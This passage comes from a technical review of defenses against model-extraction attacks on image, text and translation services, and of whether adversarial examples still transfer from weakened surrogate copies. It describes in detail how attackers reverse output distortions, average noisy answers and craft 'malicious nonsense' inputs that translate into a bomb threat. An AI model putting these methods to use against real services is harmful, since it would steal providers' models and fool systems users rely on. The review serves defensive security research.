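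A larger $\alpha$ protects more but eventually changes the top answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that as they raised $\alpha$, the service's accuracy fell to zero, while surrogates trained on its answers still reached close to 50% on handwritten digits and on a set of flower photographs. The poisoned scores remained correlated with the true ones. If the right class drops from first place to a close second, a customer who reads only the top answer gets the wrong one, but a surrogate trained on the scores still learns to give the right class a high score.

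Their own defense, adaptive misinformation, tries to spare honest users by distorting only some answers. An attacker without the target's training data has to send whatever images are available, and the target tends to be less confident about those. The provider uses the target's highest score, $y_{max}$, to decide how to answer:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{max}-\tau)}}$$

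The second network, $\hat f$, is trained to give wrong answers. The threshold is $\tau$, and $\nu$ is 1,000, which makes the switch abrupt. A query whose top score is 0.01 above the threshold gets an almost entirely true answer, and one 0.01 below it gets an almost entirely false one.

On the flower photographs, both defenses lowered the service's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. At that setting, a surrogate reached 63.6% accuracy against prediction poisoning and 14.3% against adaptive misinformation. Across their experiments, Kariyappa and Qureshi report that adaptive misinformation lowered surrogate accuracy by up to 40% while lowering accuracy for honest users by under 0.5%. But they measured the loss to honest users on test images of the same kind as the training data. Adaptive misinformation treats a customer who sends an unusual or blurred photograph as an attacker and deliberately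 returns a wrong answer.

Mazeika and colleagues developed the poisoning idea into gradient redirection, which takes less compute. The provider picks a direction $z$ to push the surrogate in, rather than just pushing its step away from the true direction. It then finds the altered scores that push the surrogate furthest along $z$, subject to a limit $\epsilon$ on the total change. To do this, it works out how much each class's score contributes to movement along $z$, then shifts up to $\epsilon/2$ of probability from the least useful classes to the most useful one. If the scores are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the classes' contributions are (0.1, −0.4, 0.3) and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the provider moves 0.1 from the second class to the third and returns (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). This takes roughly three additional runs of the proxy network per query, however many classes there are.

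If each answer pushes the surrogate away from its own correct step, pushes from different answers can point in opposite directions and average out. The full defense, GRAD², addresses this by using the same $z$ for every query, so that the pushes accumulate. It also trains the proxy on the attacker's own queries. In the experiments, the provider had all of those queries before it answered any, but a real service would have to keep retraining the proxy as they came in.

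When the attacker had photographs similar to the target's training data, GRAD² lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 91.0% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.7% to 45.9% on CUB200, while reducing the service's own accuracy by one percentage point.

In *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, Wu, Fu and colleagues replaced the separate calculation for each query with one fixed matrix $T$. The provider multiplies every score vector by $T$, whose rows each sum to 1. Entry $T_{jk}$ is the share of class $j$'s score that moves to class $k$. Wu and colleagues prove that training on the resulting scores amounts to training on wrongly labeled data, with a weight on each example. To find a good $T$, the provider simulates the attack by repeatedly training a proxy model on the distorted scores and adjusting $T$ to make the proxy worse while keeping the top answers right.

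They compared their matrix with the earlier defenses when each lowered the service's accuracy by one point. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy. "Unrelated" means the attacker's photographs show different things from the target's training data, and "similar" means they show the same sorts of things.

| Target's task and attacker's photographs | No defense | Prediction poisoning | Adaptive misinformation | GRAD² | Noise matrix |
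|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 85.17% | 80.57% | 77.10% | 77.42% | 61.79% |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 91.78% | 88.67% | 87.55% | 87.29% | 84.10% |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 51.95% | 36.56% | 39.82% | 41.21% | 28.01% |
| CIFAR-100, similar | 66.82% | 58.74% | 60.57% | 58.39% | 56.73% |
| CUB200, unrelated | 48.93% | 37.16% | 26.17% | 35.69% | 19.10% |
| CUB200, similar | 62.12% | 50.98% | 45.12% | 50.27% | 36.35% |

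Every defense reduces the surrogate's accuracy less when the attacker has images similar to the model's training data, except prediction poisoning and GRAD² on CUB200, which reduce it about equally either way. With similar images and only ten classes, even the best defense leaves a surrogate with 84% accuracy. The matrix performs best in every row, but the attackers in this comparison train on the scores exactly as they receive them, and a fixed matrix is easy to undo.

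Suppose a defense multiplies a model's scores for three classes by a matrix with 0.4 on the diagonal and 0.3 everywhere else. This turns true scores of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) into (0.39, 0.305, 0.305). An attacker who knows the matrix can recover the true scores by subtracting 0.3 from each returned score and multiplying by ten. The matrix is not hard to find. A clear picture of the first class has true scores close to (1, 0, 0), so the returned scores are close to the matrix's first row, and a clear picture of each other class reveals the remaining rows. The matrices that Wu and colleagues optimized are less regular, but any matrix with an inverse has the same weakness. Rounding the distorted scores would help here, because an error of 0.01 in a returned score becomes an error of 0.1 in the recovered one.

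### Attackers who undo the distortion

Lee and colleagues also tested three attackers who know about the defense. One gave the surrogate the same distorting layer, one changed the loss function, and one trained a small network to turn distorted scores back into true ones. On CIFAR-10 these surrogates agreed with the target on 10%, 18% and 22% of images, compared with 40% for an attacker who did nothing to counter the defense. Lee and colleagues concluded that an attacker's best option was to discard the scores.

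Later attacks did better. In D-DAE, developed by Chen and colleagues, the attacker trains their own small models, applies the defense to the outputs, and uses the many resulting pairs of true and distorted scores to train a generative network to reverse the distortion. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Caltech256, prediction poisoning cut the surrogate's accuracy from 83.00% to 66.20%, and D-DAE brought it back to 80.16%. On CUB200, D-DAE recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

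In theory, the best guess at the true score behind a distorted answer $\hat y$, measured by expected squared error, is $E[y \mid \hat y]$, the mean of all the true scores that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. For the reverse sigmoid's 0.709, that is a weighted average of 0.754 and 0.9999. Tang and colleagues' partial Bayes attack approximates this mean with a large lookup table of true scores and their distorted versions.

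Their response is ModelGuard, which comes in two versions. Both leave the top answer unchanged and keep the total change to the scores within a limit, 1.0 in the main experiments. ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker takes scores at face value, and finds the most harmful permitted scores by linear programming, a standard and efficient kind of optimization. ModelGuard-S assumes the best possible recovery, and so tries to return answers that contain as little information about the true scores as possible. For $N$ queries and $C$ classes, no method of recovery can have an expected squared error below

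$$\frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y \mid \hat Y)\right)$$

where $h(Y \mid \hat Y)$ is the uncertainty about the true scores that remains once the attacker has the returned ones. To raise it, ModelGuard-S returns the same answer for many different true scores.

The provider keeps a list of stored score vectors for each class. For each query, it searches the top class's list and returns the first vector within a set distance of the true scores. If there is none, it adds the true scores to the end of the list and returns them. Suppose the list for "sparrow" holds only (0.9, 0.06, 0.04). A picture with true scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) differs from that entry by 0.6 in total, which is within the limit, so the user receives the stored entry. A picture with scores (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) differs by 1.08, which is over the limit, so its scores become a new entry. The provider returns the first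 match rather than the nearest because the nearest could change as the list grows. An attacker who saw the same picture get two different answers would learn that its true scores lie near the border between two entries. Tang and colleagues found that, with nearest matching, repeating 50,000 queries changed between 393 and 2,443 of the answers, and averaging the two rounds brought the changed answers closer to the true scores.

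The table gives surrogate accuracy for the two datasets with the most classes. "Naive" is the accuracy when the attacker trains on the scores as returned. "Best attack" is the highest accuracy from the twelve combinations of query and recovery method tested. The service itself scored 85.67% on Caltech256 and 82.19% on CUB200. Only adaptive misinformation reduced those figures, by 1.5 points and 1 point respectively.

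| Defense | Caltech256, naive | Caltech256, D-DAE | Caltech256, best attack | CUB200, naive | CUB200, D-DAE | CUB200, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 83.00% | 83.00% | 71.28% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.53% | 75.20% | 81.76% | 63.27% | 46.10% | 66.33% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92% | 80.76% | 82.81% | 57.71% | 61.41% | 71.35% |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.20% | 80.16% | 82.80% | 49.90% | 60.94% | 71.16% |
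| Adaptive misinformation | 76.22% | 77.38% | 82.78% | 52.09% | 39.09% | 71.61% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 50.97% | 80.83% | 32.14% | 23.11% | 67.69% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 74.28% | 75.17% | 52.97% | 45.51% | 55.56% |
| Hard labels | 72.47% | 73.23% | 75.81% | 49.10% | 48.88% | 53.33% |

In the "best attack" columns, the reverse sigmoid, prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation give no protection, but the attack uses information a real attacker doesn't have. To keep the lookup table to a manageable size, Tang and colleagues filled it with samples from around each query's true scores. This advantage matters most for adaptive misinformation, where many of the returned answers come from a different network and contain little to recover. Against that defense on CUB200, D-DAE did worse than no recovery. The "best attack" figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on what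 an attacker could recover, and the D-DAE figures as what an attacker could actually achieve.

ModelGuard-S and hard labels held up even against this ceiling, because neither returns enough information for the attacker to reconstruct the original outputs. They gave almost the same protection, but the scores from ModelGuard-S are more useful to customers. With the limit at 0.75 or lower, they achieved at least 0.8 at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, compared with 0.5 for hard labels. ModelGuard-S also adds almost nothing to the response time, unlike prediction poisoning and ModelGuard-W.

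### Random noise

A defender can add random noise to hide the true scores, but an attacker can remove it by repeating the query and averaging the answers. If the noise is independent each time and has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $m$ answers has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt m$. Tang and colleagues left randomized defenses out of their study because an attacker with enough queries can reduce any of them to a fixed distortion equal to its average.

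Random wrong labels fail in the same way. Suppose a two-class service gives the right label 70% of the time and flips it otherwise. An attacker who asks three times and takes the majority answer is right 78% of the time, and one who asks eleven times is right 92% of the time. If the service gives the right label with probability $p$ above one half, the chance that the majority of $n$ answers is wrong is at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. At $p = 0.7$, 58 repetitions bring that chance below 1%. The noise multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs by a fixed factor but doesn't prevent extraction, while an honest customer who asks once gets a wrong answer 30% of the time. Repetition stops working only at $p = 0.5$, where the service is useless to customers because its labels are no better than coin flips.

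The attacker may not even need to repeat queries, because training on many similar images averages out some of the noise. When Lee and colleagues added uniform random noise to the scores of a digit classifier, the noisy service agreed with the original on only 60% of test images, but the surrogate trained on its answers agreed on about 98%. The effect was erratic. On pictures of clothing, the same kind of noise left the surrogate with only 9% agreement, but it also left the service with only 56%.

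A provider can make the noise depend only on the input, so that the same picture always gets the same answer. The attacker then gains nothing by repeating a query, but can still send several slightly shifted or rotated copies of the picture, which count as different inputs, and average the answers.

### What the top answer gives away

A paid service must usually return the correct top label, so an attacker can always train on that label and ignore the rest of the output. Lee and colleagues noted this about their own defense. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained on the top labels of the distorted outputs agreed with the target on 78% of images, compared with 40% for one trained on the distorted scores and 82% for one trained on an undefended target. ModelGuard-W's 32.14% on CUB200 likewise applies only to an attacker who doesn't use the labels, which would give 49.10%.

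An attacker can also turn hard labels back into something like scores. If the attacker sends ten altered copies of a bird photograph and gets "sparrow" seven times and "finch" three times, averaging the labels gives scores of 0.7 for sparrow and 0.3 for finch. This was the best attack on hard labels in all four of Tang and colleagues' tests. It takes several queries per picture, and it raised the surrogate's accuracy by 2.7 to 5.7 points.

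After that recovery, hard labels lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 18 points on CUB200, 7 on Caltech256, 5 on CIFAR-100 and less than 2 on CIFAR-10. If a service never changes its top answer, output defenses can't do much more damage than this to an attacker who knows about them. The damage is very small when there are only a few classes. On CIFAR-10, none of the defenses lowered the best surrogate's accuracy by more than 2.5 points.

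Defenses that change some top answers can in principle weaken a stolen model more. Adaptive misinformation returns false labels for unusual queries, and a surrogate trained on its labels alone reached only 27.27% accuracy on CUB200. GRAD² may also change the top answer, within its budget. Mazeika and colleagues found that attackers who switched to using only the top label did worse in most settings, though they kept more of their accuracy when the defense was aggressive. For both defenses, the gain depends on giving the attacker wrong answers while giving honest customers very few, which gets harder as the attacker's queries become more like those of customers.

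Hard labels also increase the number of queries an attacker needs, but this matters less if the attacker has unlabeled pictures of the right kind. Jagielski and colleagues used a semi-supervised method, which learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. With only 250 queries, it produced a surrogate for photographs of house numbers with 95.82% accuracy, against 97.36% for the target. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 87.98% and the target 95.75%. Ordinary training on 4,000 answers did slightly worse than the semi-supervised method on both tasks. The researchers expected limits on the returned information to weaken these attacks, but a defense that multiplied the 250 queries by four, or even by 64, would raise the total to only 1,000 or 16,000.

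All of these figures measure how well the surrogate does the target's task. In their main experiments, Lee, Kariyappa, Mazeika, Tang, Wu and their colleagues did not test whether adversarial examples crafted on the weakened surrogates still fool the target. When Mazeika and colleagues write that their perturbations "transfer", they mean that scores designed to mislead the proxy also mislead the attacker's network. Jagielski and colleagues did measure the transfer of adversarial examples, but from near-exact copies of undefended targets. Lee and colleagues came closest to the question when they noticed that surrogates trained on hard labels soon matched the target's top answers but were slow to match its full set of scores, even after 19,200 queries. They suggested that this might hamper an attacker crafting adversarial examples, but did not test it.

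## Do attacks still transfer from a weakened surrogate?

Attacks still transfer from a weakened surrogate, but less often. In two studies of output defenses, one on text classifiers and one on machine translation, the defense reduced the transfer rate proportionally more than it reduced the surrogate's quality. Experiments on images are less consistent. Nobody seems to have measured transfer when the attacker knows about an output defense and adjusts to it.

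### Text classifiers

He and colleagues built their targets by fine-tuning BERT, a freely available language model, on four tasks. Two targets classify the sentiment of Trustpilot and Yelp reviews, and the other two sort AG News articles into four topics and blog posts into ten. The attacker had none of the targets' training texts, so they queried the targets with Amazon reviews, or with newspaper articles for AG News. They sent each target as many texts as it had been trained on and fine-tuned their own copy of BERT on its answers. They then used this surrogate's gradients to choose which words to misspell, and sent the misspelled texts to the target.

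The provider had two kinds of defense. One was a temperature $\tau$, which divides the classifier's raw outputs $z_k$ before they become scores:

$$y_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the scores more even, one below 1 makes them more extreme, and a temperature of zero leaves only the hard label. The other defense added random noise of size $\sigma$ to every score. Each cell gives the surrogate's accuracy, then the transfer rate.

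| What the service returned | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | 85.3% / 48.6% | 94.1% / 35.5% | 90.5% / 47.5% | 88.2% / 64.9% |
| Hard labels | 84.6% / 40.2% | 93.7% / 21.6% | 90.0% / 33.0% | 85.6% / 51.4% |
| Sharper scores, $\tau = 0.5$ | 85.1% / 50.9% | 93.8% / 20.6% | 90.3% / 33.1% | 85.7% / 61.5% |
| Smoother scores, $\tau = 5$ | 85.3% / 58.7% | 94.5% / 36.1% | 90.9% / 53.3% | 86.7% / 66.7% |
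| Noise, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 85.3% / 55.0% | 93.9% / 29.2% | 90.1% / 40.3% | 85.9% / 64.0% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 85.1% / 49.7% | 93.7% / 25.4% | 90.2% / 35.4% | 85.3% / 52.2% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 82.7% / 28.3% | 92.5% / 16.6% | 89.0% / 20.0% | 81.8% / 32.8% |

Hard labels lower the surrogate's accuracy by 0.4 to 2.6 points, which a thief would hardly notice. They reduce attack transfer by 8 to 15 points without changing the service's own accuracy.

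Smoothing a classifier's scores helped the attacker. Transfer rose on all four tasks, by as much as ten points on Trustpilot. A confident classifier gives nearly all of its probability to one class, and smoothing makes the differences among the other classes large enough for a surrogate to learn from. That may be why the gain was smallest on Yelp, which has only one other class.

An attacker can also change the temperature without the provider's help. Raising every score to the power $1/5$ and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives exactly the scores that $\tau = 5$ would have produced. The same method undoes sharpening. For example, $\tau = 0.5$ turns scores of (0.8, 0.2) into (0.94, 0.06), and taking square roots and rescaling recovers (0.8, 0.2). Sharpening withstands this only if the service also rounds its scores, so that the small ones become zero.

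Moderate noise ($\sigma = 0.2$) reduced transfer by 10 to 13 points on three tasks and lowered the service's accuracy by at most 1.7 points. On Trustpilot it had no effect, and the mildest noise raised transfer by six points. He and colleagues report one figure for each setting and no variation between training runs, so differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance.

The heaviest noise produced the lowest transfer rates, but it wrecked the service. A confident classifier scores the right class near 1 and the others near 0. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on each score, any one wrong class has about an 8% chance of overtaking the right one. Yelp has one wrong class, and the service lost about 8 points. With nine wrong classes, the blog classifier lost 35. (He and colleagues call $\sigma$ a variance, but these losses fit a standard deviation.)

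| With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service's accuracy before the noise | 85.5% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Service's accuracy with the noise | 63.2% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 62.2% |
| Service's errors on ordinary texts | 36.8% | 12.2% | 23.6% | 37.8% |
| Reported transfer rate | 28.3% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 32.8% |

For the last two rows, He and colleagues do not state whether they sent the misspelled texts to the noisy service or to the original classifier. They most likely used the original classifier, because on three of the four tasks the reported transfer rate is below the noisy service's error rate on ordinary texts, and misspellings are very unlikely to make a noisy classifier more accurate.

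If so, the 28.3% on Trustpilot reflects how little the surrogate had learned about the target, which is the right thing to measure when judging the defense. The deployed service would err more often under attack, at least 37% of the time, and an attacker who only wants wrong answers could get many of them by sending ordinary reviews. This uncertainty affects only the noise rows, because hard labels and temperature never change the target's top answer, even on adversarial examples.

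### What the missing baseline hides

Calculating the share of the attacker's gain that a defense removes requires an independent baseline, which He and colleagues don't have. They do compare their gradient-based attack with three others that they class as black-box. With the smaller query budget, the best of the three reached 27.5% on Trustpilot, 18.5% on Yelp, 25.6% on AG News and 52.9% on blog posts, all well below the gradient-based attack.

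These attacks probably do use the surrogate, although they appear not to. One of them rose from 34.7% to 64.4% on blog posts when the attacker used five times as many queries to train the surrogate, and an attack that didn't use the surrogate would not have improved. The comparison therefore shows what the surrogate's gradients add, not how an attacker would do without the target's answers.

Without a baseline, we can still calculate the minimum share of the gain that hard labels removed by setting the baseline to zero, its lowest possible value. That share is 17% on Trustpilot, 39% on Yelp, 31% on AG News and 21% on blog posts. A higher baseline would make these shares larger. For example, if an independent surrogate had reached 20% on AG News, hard labels would have removed 53% of the gain.

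He and colleagues ran all of these defense experiments under conditions that favored the attacker in one respect and the provider in another. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which helps transfer. On AG News, with ordinary scores, other pairings did worse:

| Target | Surrogate | Surrogate accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
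| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

Accuracy stays within two points throughout the table while the transfer rate more than halves. Some of that drop may occur because the targets, RoBERTa and XLNet, are more robust to typos. Still, a mismatch in architecture appears to reduce transfer about as much as hard labels do, and a provider only has to keep its architecture secret to get this protection. He and colleagues never combined the two, so it is unknown whether their effects add up.

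The query budget was the condition that favored the provider. When the attacker received ordinary scores, five times as many queries raised transfer by 8 points on Yelp, 6 on AG News and 12 on blog posts, but not on Trustpilot. An attacker who gets only hard labels might also recover some of the lost transfer by sending more queries.

### Machine translation

A translation service returns text without scores, so its owner can't defend it by rounding them. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) altered the translations instead, in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*.

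The attack in their transfer test produces what they call malicious nonsense. The attacker translates a threatening sentence with the surrogate, then uses the surrogate's gradients to replace pieces of the input one at a time while keeping the translation the same. The result looks like gibberish but still translates into the threat. Google's service translated one such string into the German for "I will bomb the country". With no defense in place, examples crafted on surrogates of the commercial systems Google, Bing and Systran transferred 17.5%, 14.5% and 11.0% of the time, respectively.

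Wallace and colleagues also crafted examples on a model trained on public translation data, without any of Google's output. These examples fooled Google's system 8.8% of the time, about half as often as examples crafted on the surrogate. So even if a defense had completely prevented extraction, an attacker could still have succeeded about half as often.

The defense adapts prediction poisoning to text, so the provider has to look for a whole translation that sends the surrogate's training in the wrong direction:

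1. It translates the sentence as usual, which gives $y$, and computes the training gradient that $y$ would produce in a surrogate. As a stand-in for the attacker's model, it uses ten saved versions of a translation model of its own, from ten stages of training.
2. It generates 100 alternative translations by five different search and sampling methods, 20 from each.
3. It discards every alternative that is too different from $y$. The measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how far two translations share the same words and phrases, and the threshold $m$ is 90, 80 or 70.
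4. From the set $C$ of alternatives that remain, it returns the one whose gradient points furthest away from the gradient of $y$:

$$\tilde y = \arg\min_{y' \in C} \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, y'),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $\theta$ is the weights of the provider's stand-in for the surrogate. The service returns the ordinary translation $y$ if no alternative passes the threshold or if the angle is smaller than average. This happened for 62% to 73% of sentences.

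The changes are small. In one of their examples, the target translates a German sentence as "other places in the country had similar rooms". The alternatives include "other sites in the country had similar rooms", which is harmless, and "another place in the country had similar rooms", which is wrong.

Wallace and colleagues trained surrogates on the defended output of a German-to-English system, crafted malicious nonsense from 400 sentences, and sent it to the target. As a baseline, they trained two models on separate halves of the data, and attacks transferred between them 11.5% of the time. The table shows the share of the gain over this baseline that the defense removed. At a threshold of 70, for example, transfer fell from 38% to 27%, so the share is $(38 - 27)/(38 - 11.5) = 42\%$.

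| Threshold $m$ | Similarity of surrogate's output to target's (BLEU) | Transfer rate | Share of gain removed, baseline 11.5% | Share if the baseline were 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 69.7 | 38.0% | none | none |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% | 21% | 31% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% | 32% | 47% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% | 42% | 61% |

Wallace and colleagues call their baseline "very rough", and the last column shows how much depends on it. Their two baseline models were each trained on half the data and shared no training sentences, but the surrogate in the defense test was trained on the same source sentences as the target. An attacker who had those sentences and their human translations could train an independent model on all of them, and its attacks might well transfer more than 11.5% of the time, though a real attacker is unlikely to have that data.

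If we treat the 400 sentences as separate samples for each setting, the 11-point drop at the strictest setting is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 5.5-point drop at the mildest setting is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The defense worsens the provider's own translations and requires more computing. At one setting, it lowered the target's BLEU score against human translations from 34.6 to 33.8, and the surrogate's from 34.5 to 32.7. Thresholds below 70 lowered the target's score much more. The defense also needs 100 extra translations per request and a gradient for each, which would be very expensive for a service the size of Google's.

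The test also favored the defense, because the surrogate and the provider's stand-in for it were both Transformers, the standard architecture for translation. The provider had in effect guessed the attacker's architecture. Wallace and colleagues had earlier copied undefended systems successfully with a different, convolutional architecture, but they did not try one against the defense. It is unclear whether the target's defense was running when they scored the attacks. If it was, and success required the target to output exactly the same threat, rewording some answers would lower the success rate even for attacks built on a perfect surrogate.

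### Image classifiers

Some of the evidence on images agrees with the text results. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) report that confidence scores helped adversarial examples transfer, whereas labels alone were enough to train an accurate surrogate. They also found that using the target's architecture for the surrogate improved transfer, while a more complex architecture could improve accuracy.

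The digit experiments by Zhou and colleagues can be read as a test of hard labels as a defense. By the formula, hard labels removed more than the whole gain for all four methods of crafting adversarial examples, although the baseline in those experiments had the target's own training data. MetaMind returned only hard labels, and they did not protect it.

More recent attacks on targets that return only hard labels work with much smaller alterations. Wang et al. (2021), in *Black-Box Dissector*, crafted adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel, about a tenth of the change used against MetaMind. With earlier extraction methods and five surrogate architectures, the transfer rate was between 43% and 67%, apart from one combination at 16%. Their method, designed for hard labels, raised these rates by roughly 5 to 16 percentage points. They give no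 figures for surrogates trained on scores or trained without the target, so the effect of hard labels alone is unknown.

The strongest claim for an output defense comes from Kilcher and Hofmann (2017), in *The best defense is a good offense*. They aimed it specifically at surrogate-based attacks. For each query, the provider shifts every score by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction makes the surrogate's training step as large as possible:

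$$y^* = y + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_y \,\|\nabla_\theta\, c(F_\theta, x, y)\|_2\big)$$

The provider uses its own model $F_\theta$ to calculate this because it expects the attacker's model to come to resemble it. A shift as small as 0.003 was enough. On digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, the defense reduced surrogates of ten architectures to little better than guessing, and adversarial examples crafted on them barely affected the target. The target's top answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time.

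The small shift has a surprisingly large effect, given how little rounding to one decimal place achieved in Tang and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that the shift can push scores below zero. The usual loss contains the term $-y_k \log p_k$, so if $y_k$ is negative, the surrogate can keep lowering its loss by driving $p_k$ toward zero, and training never settles. Kilcher and Hofmann found that clipping the scores to between 0 and 1 and dividing by their sum removed the shift's effect. Attackers could do this to the scores they receive. Kilcher and Hofmann also describe two other ways to rescale the scores that they say keep the defense working, although one weakened it in some cases.

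The attacker would also notice, because most of these surrogates reached over 60% accuracy on digits from the 150 labeled images the attacker began with, and querying the defended service made them worse. Kilcher and Hofmann concede in a footnote that the attacker can then use only the top labels, though they argue this is costly. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) notes the same weakness in other defenses that don't change the top label. Against an informed attacker, such a defense can't reduce transfer below what hard labels alone would allow.

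### Can a ruined copy still carry an attack?

In the text experiments, anti-extraction defenses reduced attack transfer more than they reduced the surrogate's quality, the opposite of the common worry that they could ruin a surrogate as a product but leave it good enough for an attack. Hard labels left He and colleagues' surrogates almost as accurate as before but cut the transfer rate by 17% to 39% of its original value. In machine translation, the surrogate's quality fell by about 5% in one setting, and the transfer rate fell by 29% in the strictest setting. A provider who judged these defenses only by the surrogate's accuracy would have thought them nearly useless.

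An experiment on images supports the worry that attacks still transfer. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested a monitor that blocks an account once its queries look too unlike the target's training data. The attacker gets true answers, but few of them. In the table, the attacker could make up to 100,000 queries and used unrelated photographs.

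| Target's task | Surrogate accuracy, no monitor | Surrogate accuracy, monitor | Transfer rate, no monitor | Transfer rate, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 classes | 81.10% | 12.24% | 78.74% | 55.79% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 93.96% | 6.74% | 94.56% | 37.94% |
| House numbers, 10 classes | 92.57% | 15.67% | 91.30% | 26.87% |

On the clothing task, the surrogate was barely more accurate than random guessing, yet over half of the adversarial examples crafted on it still fooled the target. Pal and colleagues tested two other kinds of attacker on each task, one that sent random images and one that sent altered versions of relevant images. In all nine combinations of attacker and task, the surrogate's accuracy fell by a larger proportion than the transfer rate.

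Pal and colleagues take the fall in both measures as evidence that the monitor foiled the attacks. A 56% transfer rate is high for a foiled attack, but it may have little to do with the surrogate, because a large enough change to an image in almost any direction will fool a classifier. Without an independent baseline, or a control that adds random noise of the same size, we can't tell how much of the 56% came from what the surrogate learned. On clothing, the monitor would have removed 80% of the gain over the baseline if the baseline were 50%, but 29% if it were zero.

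The text and image results probably differ more because of how the surrogates learned than because of the type of data. He and colleagues' surrogates started from BERT, which had already been trained on a large amount of text, so a few of the target's answers were enough to make them accurate. On AG News, cutting the queries to a tenth lowered accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.1%. Making the answers less detailed therefore had little effect on accuracy, but it reduced transfer, which depends on finer detail about the target. Pal and colleagues' surrogates learned from the target's answers alone, and blocking the account early left them with too few to learn the task. This explanation fits the figures, but no experiment has varied the defense and the surrogate's starting point separately.

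So neither measure predicts the other. A useless copy can still yield working attacks, but a defense can also remove the ability to attack before it makes the copy useless.

The remaining transfer rate also matters because attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $T$, an attacker needs $1/T$ attempts on average. Hard labels raise that number from 2.8 to 4.6 on Yelp, where they had their largest proportional effect, and from 2.1 to 2.5 on Trustpilot. In practice, attempts on the same text are not independent, because no typo works on some texts, but a few more tries will often take little extra effort.

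### What a sound test would report

None of these studies of output defenses measured transfer with an attacker who adjusts to the defense. The attackers in He et al. and Wallace et al. train on whatever the service returns. Pal et al. tested attackers who knew about their monitor, but reported only whether it caught them.

Later work on defenses has mostly not measured transfer. *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists adversarial attacks among the dangers of extraction and says fidelity is the measure that matters to an attacker planning them. But it reports only the surrogate's accuracy, including against D-DAE, the attack that reconstructs distorted scores, on the grounds that fidelity followed the same trend. *D-ADD* (2025) excludes copies made for crafting adversarial examples, because they are built to match the target's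 decision boundary and are much less accurate than other copies. *Model-Guardian* (2025) judges its defense by how much it lowers the clone's accuracy. Measurements from 2025 or 2026 of transfer under an output defense are hard to find, if there are any.

A sound test would start by measuring how often attacks transfer from three surrogates, using the same inputs and attack method: one extracted without the defense, one extracted with it, and one built independently. The independent surrogate should be the best the attacker could realistically get without querying the target, such as a public model fine-tuned on public data. The test should also apply random changes of the same size to the inputs, to show how much of the success rate any change would achieve. Because the size of the change has such a large effect, the test should cover several sizes, including ones small enough to escape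 notice.

The test also has to state which model receives the adversarial examples. Testing on the original model shows what the surrogate learned, while testing on the defended service shows what a real attacker would achieve. The two results will differ whenever the defense changes some top answers. Counting only inputs that the target classified correctly before they were altered would keep its ordinary mistakes out of the transfer rate.

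The attacker should know the defense and choose the best response to it. If $a$ stands for one way of using the target's answers, the share of the gain removed becomes

$$\frac{\max_a T_0(a) - \max_a T_d(a)}{\max_a T_0(a) - T_b}$$

The options for $a$ would include:

- training on the top label alone;
- averaging the answers to several altered copies of the same input;
- reconstructing or smoothing the scores;
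- changing the surrogate's architecture;
- spending more queries.

The attacker could choose between the resulting surrogates by testing a few examples from each on the target. Letting the attacker adapt can also make a defense look better, because an attacker facing no defense can choose a surrogate too. On AG News, smoothing the scores would have raised the undefended transfer rate from 47.5% to 53.3%. Compared with that higher rate, hard labels lower transfer by 20 points rather than 14.5.

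Combined defenses need a separate measurement for each part. Jiang and colleagues' framework includes adversarial training, so if a transfer test of the whole framework gave a low rate, the credit might belong to that and not to the parts that distort answers. (They also found adversarially trained targets harder to copy accurately, whereas Khaled and colleagues found them easier.)

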